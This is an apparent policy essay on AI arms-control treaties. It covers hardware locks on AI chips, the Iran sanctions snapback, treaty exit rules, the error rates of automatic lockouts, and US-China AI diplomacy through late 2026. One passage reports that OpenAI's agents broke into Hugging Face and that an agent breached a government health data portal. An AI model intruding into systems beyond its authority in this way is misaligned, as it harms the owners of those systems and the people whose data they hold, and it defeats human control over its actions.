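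Old chips would take a long time to wear out. Epoch AI notes that experts disagree about how long AI hardware lasts, but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. If 5 percent of the 200,000 old chips failed every year, about 155,000 would still work after five years. Companies usually retire chips before they fail because newer ones use less electricity for the same work, but that saving would matter little to a secret military project. This supports MIRI's rule that retired chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction.

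Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming graphics cards out of their analysis, and a treaty would probably exempt them too, because registering every gamer's computer would lose it a great deal of public support. Again, whether the exemption is safe depends on the cap. A top gaming card does roughly a tenth of an H100's work. Exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take 80 H100s or about 800 gaming cards, while exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 800,000 gaming cards. Slow connections between the cards would raise both numbers, but better methods for training over slow connections would lower them again.

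## The Iran snapback and the problems of automatic enforcement

Finding a hidden data center would achieve little if other governments could not agree on a response. The powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran foresaw this problem. They were willing to lift United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program, but some doubted that the UN would restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits. They therefore included a clause, soon known as the snapback, under which the sanctions would return unless the UN voted to keep them lifted.

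### Reversing the default

A resolution of the 15-member UN Security Council needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Under that rule, new sanctions on Iran would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. The legal scholar Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes how the negotiators solved this in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. The procedure has three steps:

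1. Any state in the deal may notify the Council of a problem that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one and hold a vote within 30 days of the notification.
3. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

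Russia could normally veto sanctions on Iran. Under this clause, Britain or France could end the sanctions relief by vetoing its continuation, and Russia could not veto the return of sanctions.

Galbraith divides any such trigger into who can pull it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to have effect. The Iran clause set very low thresholds for the first two, since one state's belief was enough. Galbraith thought this lawful "with little room to spare," and worth the risk because the deal depended on it, but recommended higher thresholds in most future cases. For example, the negotiators could have required two permanent members to agree, or a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

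### Ten years of waiting

According to France's representative at the Council, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019. Britain, France and Germany did not notify the Council until August 28, 2025. *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (bne IntelliNews) reports their statement that Iran by then held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The reversed default had removed the veto, but a government still had to decide to act.

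The snapback clause's expiry date probably forced the decision. The clause would lapse on October 18, 2025, and because snapback needed 30 days to take effect, the three governments had to trigger it by mid-September. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on September 9, but the governments judged this insufficient.

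On September 19 the Council rejected a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favor, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, and the six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT on September 28.

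Russia's representative had already announced that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and so lost the right to complain. Iran's UN mission added that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, which takes up to 35 days. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

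### What the clause settled

The snapback clause determined when the sanctions returned and exactly which measures applied, and Russia and China could not block either. The two countries still did not accept that the sanctions had returned.

Governments also do most of the work of applying sanctions. Britain had to reapply 121 designations of people and organizations under its own law, according to Wired-Gov's *Statement on the UK reimposing UN sanctions on Iran*, and the European Union had to restore its measures too. A state that considers the snapback void can do nothing. The sanctions returned by default, but the UN bodies that were supposed to supervise them still needed ordinary votes. In September 2026 the sanctions committee still had no chair. On September 17 Russia and China vetoed another year's mandate for the experts who would have monitored violations, after rejecting all eight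 candidates for the panel, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported.

An earlier attempt to use the clause had failed because other states disputed who could trigger it. The United States left the deal in May 2018 but invoked the snapback in August 2020. It argued in a memorandum circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, regardless of its actions on the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and almost nobody applied the sanctions that Washington declared restored.

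A lock on AI chips would not depend on recognition in this way. A chip that holds an American public key will accept a valid American signature even if every other government thinks the United States has forfeited its right to sign. This would prevent disputes over whether sanctions are in force, but in 2020 a similar mechanism would have let the United States reimpose sanctions on Iran after leaving the nuclear deal. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for removing the key of a member that leaves, and the departing member would try to block the removal.

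The snapback was also one-sided. It could punish Iran for breaking the deal, but the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions without any comparable penalty. China's representative blamed that departure for Iran's later breaches. Whether or not that is right, a weaker party to an AI treaty would have good reason to ask that any automatic penalty apply to everyone.

### Leaving with notice

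Most arms control treaties let a member leave lawfully. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state may withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of the original notice period remained. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

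The United States followed the exit terms when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted missile defenses. It gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Within days, it began work on missile interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and, the day after it took effect, abandoned another arms treaty, START II. Nobody accused Washington of cheating, but the treaty restrained it for only six months once it wanted to leave.

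Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. By November 2026 its parliament had registered bills to withdraw and was waiting for a decision by the country's leaders, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Other states would get three months' notice, but they would not know how far Iran was from a bomb. UN inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

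A technical lock could enforce a notice period, which a treaty cannot do by itself. If chips kept their limits for 90 days after a signed notice of withdrawal, a government could not shorten the period to one day by declaration. North Korea's maneuver also suggests that the period should restart in full if a government suspends its notice and later revives it.

### When a machine pulls the trigger

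The delay from 2019 to 2025 is an argument for taking the decision away from governments. A detector in the chips could recognize a forbidden training run and lock the chips at once. But large AI jobs are common and breaches would presumably be rare, so even a good detector would mostly lock out people who had done nothing wrong.

Suppose operators run 10,000 large jobs a year and one is a breach. The detector catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of lawful jobs.

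- Expected correct lockouts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Expected wrongful lockouts: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- Chance that any given lockout is justified: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8 percent

Even a detector that never missed a breach would raise the share of justified lockouts to only 9 percent. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for even half the lockouts to be justified. Successful deterrence would lower the share. If a breach occurred only once in ten years, less than 1 percent of lockouts would be justified.

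Current tools are far from a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. Ansari described software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers. If that meant wrongly flagging 5 percent of lawful jobs, it would cause about 500 wrongful lockouts a year.

A second detector could help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, both would wrongly flag the same job only once in a million, and about 99 percent of lockouts would be justified, though the detection rate would fall to 81 percent. But two detectors that measure similar things will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second one confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, only 14 percent of lockouts would be justified.

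Ten wrongful lockouts may still be acceptable. On the original figures, the lock is worth having if stopping a breach prevents more than about 11 times the harm that a wrongful lockout does. Someone who thinks a forbidden run risks a global catastrophe will easily accept that trade. But the calculation leaves out the political effects. If American and Chinese chips share a lock, ten times a year some operator will lose access to its computers for no good reason, and some officials will suspect the other side.

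### Chips that lapse by accident

A mass lockout can happen without a faulty detector. On the night of May 3, 2019, the web browser Firefox began disabling its users' add-ons, the small programs that block advertisements or store passwords, although the add-ons had not changed. Firefox accepts only add-ons signed by its maker, Mozilla, and a certificate used to verify the signing key had expired because nobody had renewed it in time.

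Mozilla sent out a replacement certificate within about 12 hours, which made the old signatures valid again. Firefox checked signatures roughly once a day, at different times for different users, so some people never noticed the problem. Others waited longer for the fix because Mozilla first sent it through a channel they had turned off for privacy. Users of Tor Browser, a privacy tool based on Firefox, temporarily lost an add-on that protected them from malicious websites.

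The same accident on treaty chips would be harder to repair. A courier would have to take the replacement to any data center without an internet connection. The replacement might also need signatures from several governments, one of which could see an advantage in delaying.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless want the rules on flexHEG devices to expire. They propose that each version of the firmware last for, say, three months by the device's own clock, after which the device locks unless its owner has installed a new version. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and later versions might last longer.

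Making old versions expire prevents two kinds of evasion that would be possible if owners could keep them and merely report which version they were using. If devices could return to an old version, a state could report that it was using the new rules and then revert. Even if devices could not revert, a state could delay its own update until everyone else had updated, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

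Automatic expiry also lets any approver threaten to shut down every device. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union must all sign each version, and China refuses. Every device would stop when the three months run out. The danger is greatest if China has secretly unlocked its own chips, because refusing would then disable only its rivals' chips.

### Who may grant more time

Aarne and Petrie propose requiring fewer signatures to extend the old version than to adopt a new one. In the simplest case, a single approver could extend it, so nobody could block the chips' use by refusing to sign. But then one state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and run its hidden data centers under those. Its chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

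Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this trick harder but makes blackmail easier. With five approvers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | States that could secretly extend them | States that could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, so raising one lowers the other. A majority rule splits the total evenly. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage over a leading state.

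They suggest two additions that would make secret extensions harder without helping blackmailers. Chips could report remotely which version they run and refuse to go back to an older one, although a state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a sealed device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to issue two conflicting versions. How such a device would work in detail is still an open question.

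A treaty could also make emergency restrictions, rather than permissions, expire by default. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It lets the head of the proposed agency immediately lower the limit on training runs if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it by consensus, or by majority vote if it reaches no consensus within 24 hours. Supporters of the emergency limit would need enough votes to keep it, just as Iran's supporters needed enough votes to keep the sanctions lifted.

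### A floor under the lock, and rules that only loosen

Instead of stopping completely when its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset like the one Aarne and Petrie would give to chips that serve users. They compare this ruleset to a bill of rights, because the approvers could not later take it away. They would have it always permit small clusters, up to roughly the size that malicious actors could obtain anyway.

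If the baseline allowed clusters of 16 H100s, a government with a million idle chips could divide them into 62,500 such clusters. Each could answer users' questions with existing models, but a cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The devices would have to limit the connections between clusters, because otherwise the operator could rejoin them.

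With a good baseline, a state would gain much less leverage by refusing to sign, perhaps so little that extensions would be unnecessary. Majority voting on the rules would also be easier to accept, because an outvoted state could let its rules lapse and keep its everyday services. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Another protection is a ratchet, a rule that later versions can only loosen the limits. Voluntary updates would have this effect. Nobody would then have to fear a future majority adding surveillance or singling out one country's chips.

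But a ratchet would also keep a treaty from lowering its cap on training as algorithms improve. The approach makes sense only if the limits start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a major accident convinces governments that AI is dangerous without showing them how dangerous. The first devices would then block all work above a moderate size except specific tasks, such as running approved models, and the approvers would allow more tasks as they learned more. Even then, work below the size limit could later become dangerous.

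### Slowing down, appealing and leaving slowly

A milder penalty than a lockout is to slow the chips while reviewers investigate an alarm, but any work this saves an innocent operator is work a cheater could also do. Over a 14-day review at a tenth of normal speed, an innocent operator loses 12.6 days of work and a cheater gains 1.4. At half speed, both figures are seven days. Slowing mainly helps services that cannot tolerate a complete stop, such as a hospital's diagnostic software, which may need only a small share of the machines.

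An appeal before the lock closes would reduce mistakes more effectively. Suppose reviewers cleared nine of every ten false alarms and mistakenly cleared one real breach in ten. The ten wrongful lockouts a year would fall to one, and about 45 percent of the remaining lockouts would be justified. But the run would continue during the appeal. In seven days, a million chips at 40 percent of peak speed perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap. Slowing the chips to a tenth of that speed during the appeal would cut the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵. Without the slowdown, the same chips could finish a run at the cap within the snapback's 30-day delay.

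Appeals can also protect operators against a slow regulator. The draft on If Anyone Builds It lets the agency extend its review of a training run as often as it likes, but also lets members appeal excessive delays to the agency's head or council.

The same reasoning about time applies to exit. A lock could let a government leave lawfully by signing a notice. This would start a countdown on the chips, and every member's chips would then unlock on the same day so that nobody gains a head start. The table shows how long the other members would have between the notice and the end of the departing state's first 10²⁷ FLOP run, if that state has a million chips running at 40 percent of peak speed.

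| Exit rule | Time from notice to a finished run |
|---|---|
| Immediate release | 29 days |
| 90 days' notice, as in the NPT | About 4 months |
| Six months' notice, as in the ABM Treaty | About 7 months |
| 90 days' notice, then a tenth of the chips each month | About 7 months |
| No lawful exit | Until the state breaks the lock or builds new chips |

How slow an exit must be depends on how long the other states need to respond. If they need six months to restart their own programs or prepare sanctions, 90 days' notice with an immediate release of all chips leaves them three months short. Releasing the chips in batches would give them enough time without making the departing state wait longer for its first chips.

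Fewer governments would accept a lock with no exit, though it looks the most binding, and those that did would have more reason to look for a secret way around it. A government that can leave with seven months' notice may prefer that to a covert program that could fail or be discovered. The notice would also give everyone the same warning, but it might start the race the treaty was meant to prevent, since rivals would begin preparing the day they received it.

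The countdown works only if the lock holds until the countdown ends. During those months the departing government would have little left to lose by attacking the chips, so inspectors would have to stay until the last day. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002, ten days before it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

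## What Washington and Beijing have accepted so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military operations. Neither had accepted a limit on its own training runs or any foreign control over its chips.

### A dialogue and a hotline

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

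*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange in November. The passages on AI set no penalty and do not specify what either side must report.

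The channel's usefulness depended on details the governments had not published. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

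The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave both governments a reason to want a hotline. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. If agents like these got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. A treaty with automatic penalties would need the same kind of contact to sort out false alarms. But a hotline cannot stop a training run, and a cheating government can lie on it.

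### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

The best-known result concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report raises the question of whether a commander would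 have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Xi had reached a similar but narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024, when both said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wider version would be very hard to verify, because an outsider who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had weighed the machine's advice or accepted it automatically.

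Military officials from the two countries also met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on December 3 that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting that year. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished.

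### Two kinds of reluctance

Trump has described AI mainly as a contest, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

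Xi's language is more favorable to cooperation. He told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form exclusive blocs. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, asks states to respect each other's sovereignty when supplying AI products abroad and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

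Beijing aims these principles largely at American export controls, but they would also make it awkward for China to accept a chip that needs an American signature. A jointly controlled lock might be compatible with the principles, since it would give China equal power over American chips. Neither government had publicly proposed such a lock.

### Promises by companies

On September 29, Trump and six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, with no automatic penalty. China cannot rely on it, because China is not a party and the American government did not promise to limit itself.

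Some AI executives had asked for more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. The evaluators could verify what a company was doing but could not overrule it. Companies would find it harder to coordinate the pace on their own, because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law unless the government approves.

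Foreign governments may not treat a company's promise as separate from American policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a superhuman Go program, as an extension of American state power. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese planner would have to consider whether a company could keep a voluntary promise if its government customer wanted the promise dropped.

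### Who has accepted conditions on chips

The states that have accepted outside conditions on AI hardware are buyers, most clearly the Gulf states. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to align its security rules with those of the United States, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home.

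In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. If each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, one company's full allotment would take roughly 11 months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed.

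These conditions bind the buyers mostly through the risk of losing future sales. The public summary of the 2025 approvals mentions no power to switch off chips after delivery, though the detailed terms are not public. If G42 broke its promises, Washington could refuse more chips, spare parts and support, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running unless someone shut them down on site. Washington also has influence through American companies that operate data centers in the region, because they must obey American law wherever they work.

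The Gulf states accepted these terms in return for chips they could not otherwise get in comparable numbers or quality. They also depend on the United States for military protection, and would lose more by offending it than by letting it inspect their data centers. NATO allies accepted American keys on nuclear weapons that they did not own. The United States already has the chips and most of the companies that design them, so accepting a lock would mean giving something up and getting only restraint by others in return.

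China's restrictions on H200 imports and its suspicions about the H20 are a better guide to how a great power behaves. Bessent, an American official, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, but there could be other reasons.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in foreign data centers to Chinese customers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. With these rules, Washington is seeking outside control over China's access to computing, but it has shown no sign of accepting such control over its own.

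### Why a great power would refuse

The military objection is the most immediate. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same companies train models for the public and for the armed forces, so a cap on their largest training runs would also limit what the Pentagon could buy. Even military sites exempt from the cap would need some inspection.

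Inspection itself gives states a reason to refuse arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that a rival could exploit the information. Often no level of inspection does both. They found this problem in three cases: Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

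AI chips raise the same difficulty, since a register of data centers would also show an adversary what to strike, and hitting a few dozen large sites could destroy much of a country's computing capacity. Devices that report only whether a run stayed below a cap would reveal less, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips are. Relative strength is also harder to judge in AI than in planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same information and disagree about who was ahead.

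American law makes it difficult for a president to promise anything that lasts. A president can sign an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, yet President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. A later Congress can also repeal any law that Congress passes. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can both ratify and end treaties.

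Locks on chips appeal to treaty designers partly because they would hold despite all this. But that strengthens the objection at home, because a foreign government could keep a restriction in force after American voters had elected people to end it. Without locks, political pressure is unlikely to hold a president to the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country.

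Finally, each government fears that the other would keep going if it paused. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, which argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China." It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the United States fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

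A lock that bound both countries would answer this objection, but only if each believed the other had no hidden chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

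### Why a great power might accept

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to accept a commitment device even if it distrusts its rival. Roussel and colleagues model this choice for two states, one of which may be ahead. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

In a simplified model, two equally matched states value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a joint pause at 0.5. A state that races alone always wins unless it causes a catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time, and their independent risks of causing a catastrophe combine to about 28 percent.

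- If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, compared with 0.5 for pausing too. Racing pays if C is below about 2.3.
- If the rival races, racing is worth 0.36 − 0.28C, compared with −0.15C for pausing. Racing pays if C is below about 2.8.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.3 | Race | Race | Enforcement, or a penalty large enough to deter |
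| 2.3 to 2.8 | Pause | Race | Proof that the rival has paused |
| Above 2.8 | Pause | Pause | Nothing |

Roussel and colleagues call the three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Even in Preemption, both states would be better off with a joint pause than with a joint race, which is worth at most 0.36 to each. Both would therefore gain from a lock that neither could break, although each would be tempted to break it. In Trust, verification could be enough.

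The thresholds fall if losing is less bad. If the loser of the race still kept 0.3 of the prize and a joint pause were worth 0.65, the thresholds would be about 1.3 and 1.7. Roussel and colleagues find the same effect in their fuller model, published in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They also find a fourth case, Subversion, in which the leader is worried enough to pause but the follower still races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The leader would then have the stronger interest in a lock.

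All four cases depend on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing. In the surveys they cite, covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. In one American poll, 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But governments decide whether to sign treaties, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

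A state might also accept limits to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a rival serves a state's own interest, because a rival that expects to be dominated may strike first. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, giving up some ability to win a nuclear war. That is a precedent for restraint but not for foreign control, since Washington chose its own forces and could change them.

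The follower's motive is different. It wants to bind the leader while it still has something to trade. On that reasoning China should be pressing for locks on American chips, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a follower that expects to catch up would also be limiting its own future lead. It may want a binding limit only once it has given up hope of catching up, and by then the leader would have less reason to agree. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him readier to talk to Beijing about AI. That confidence also gives him little reason to let Beijing hold a key to American chips.
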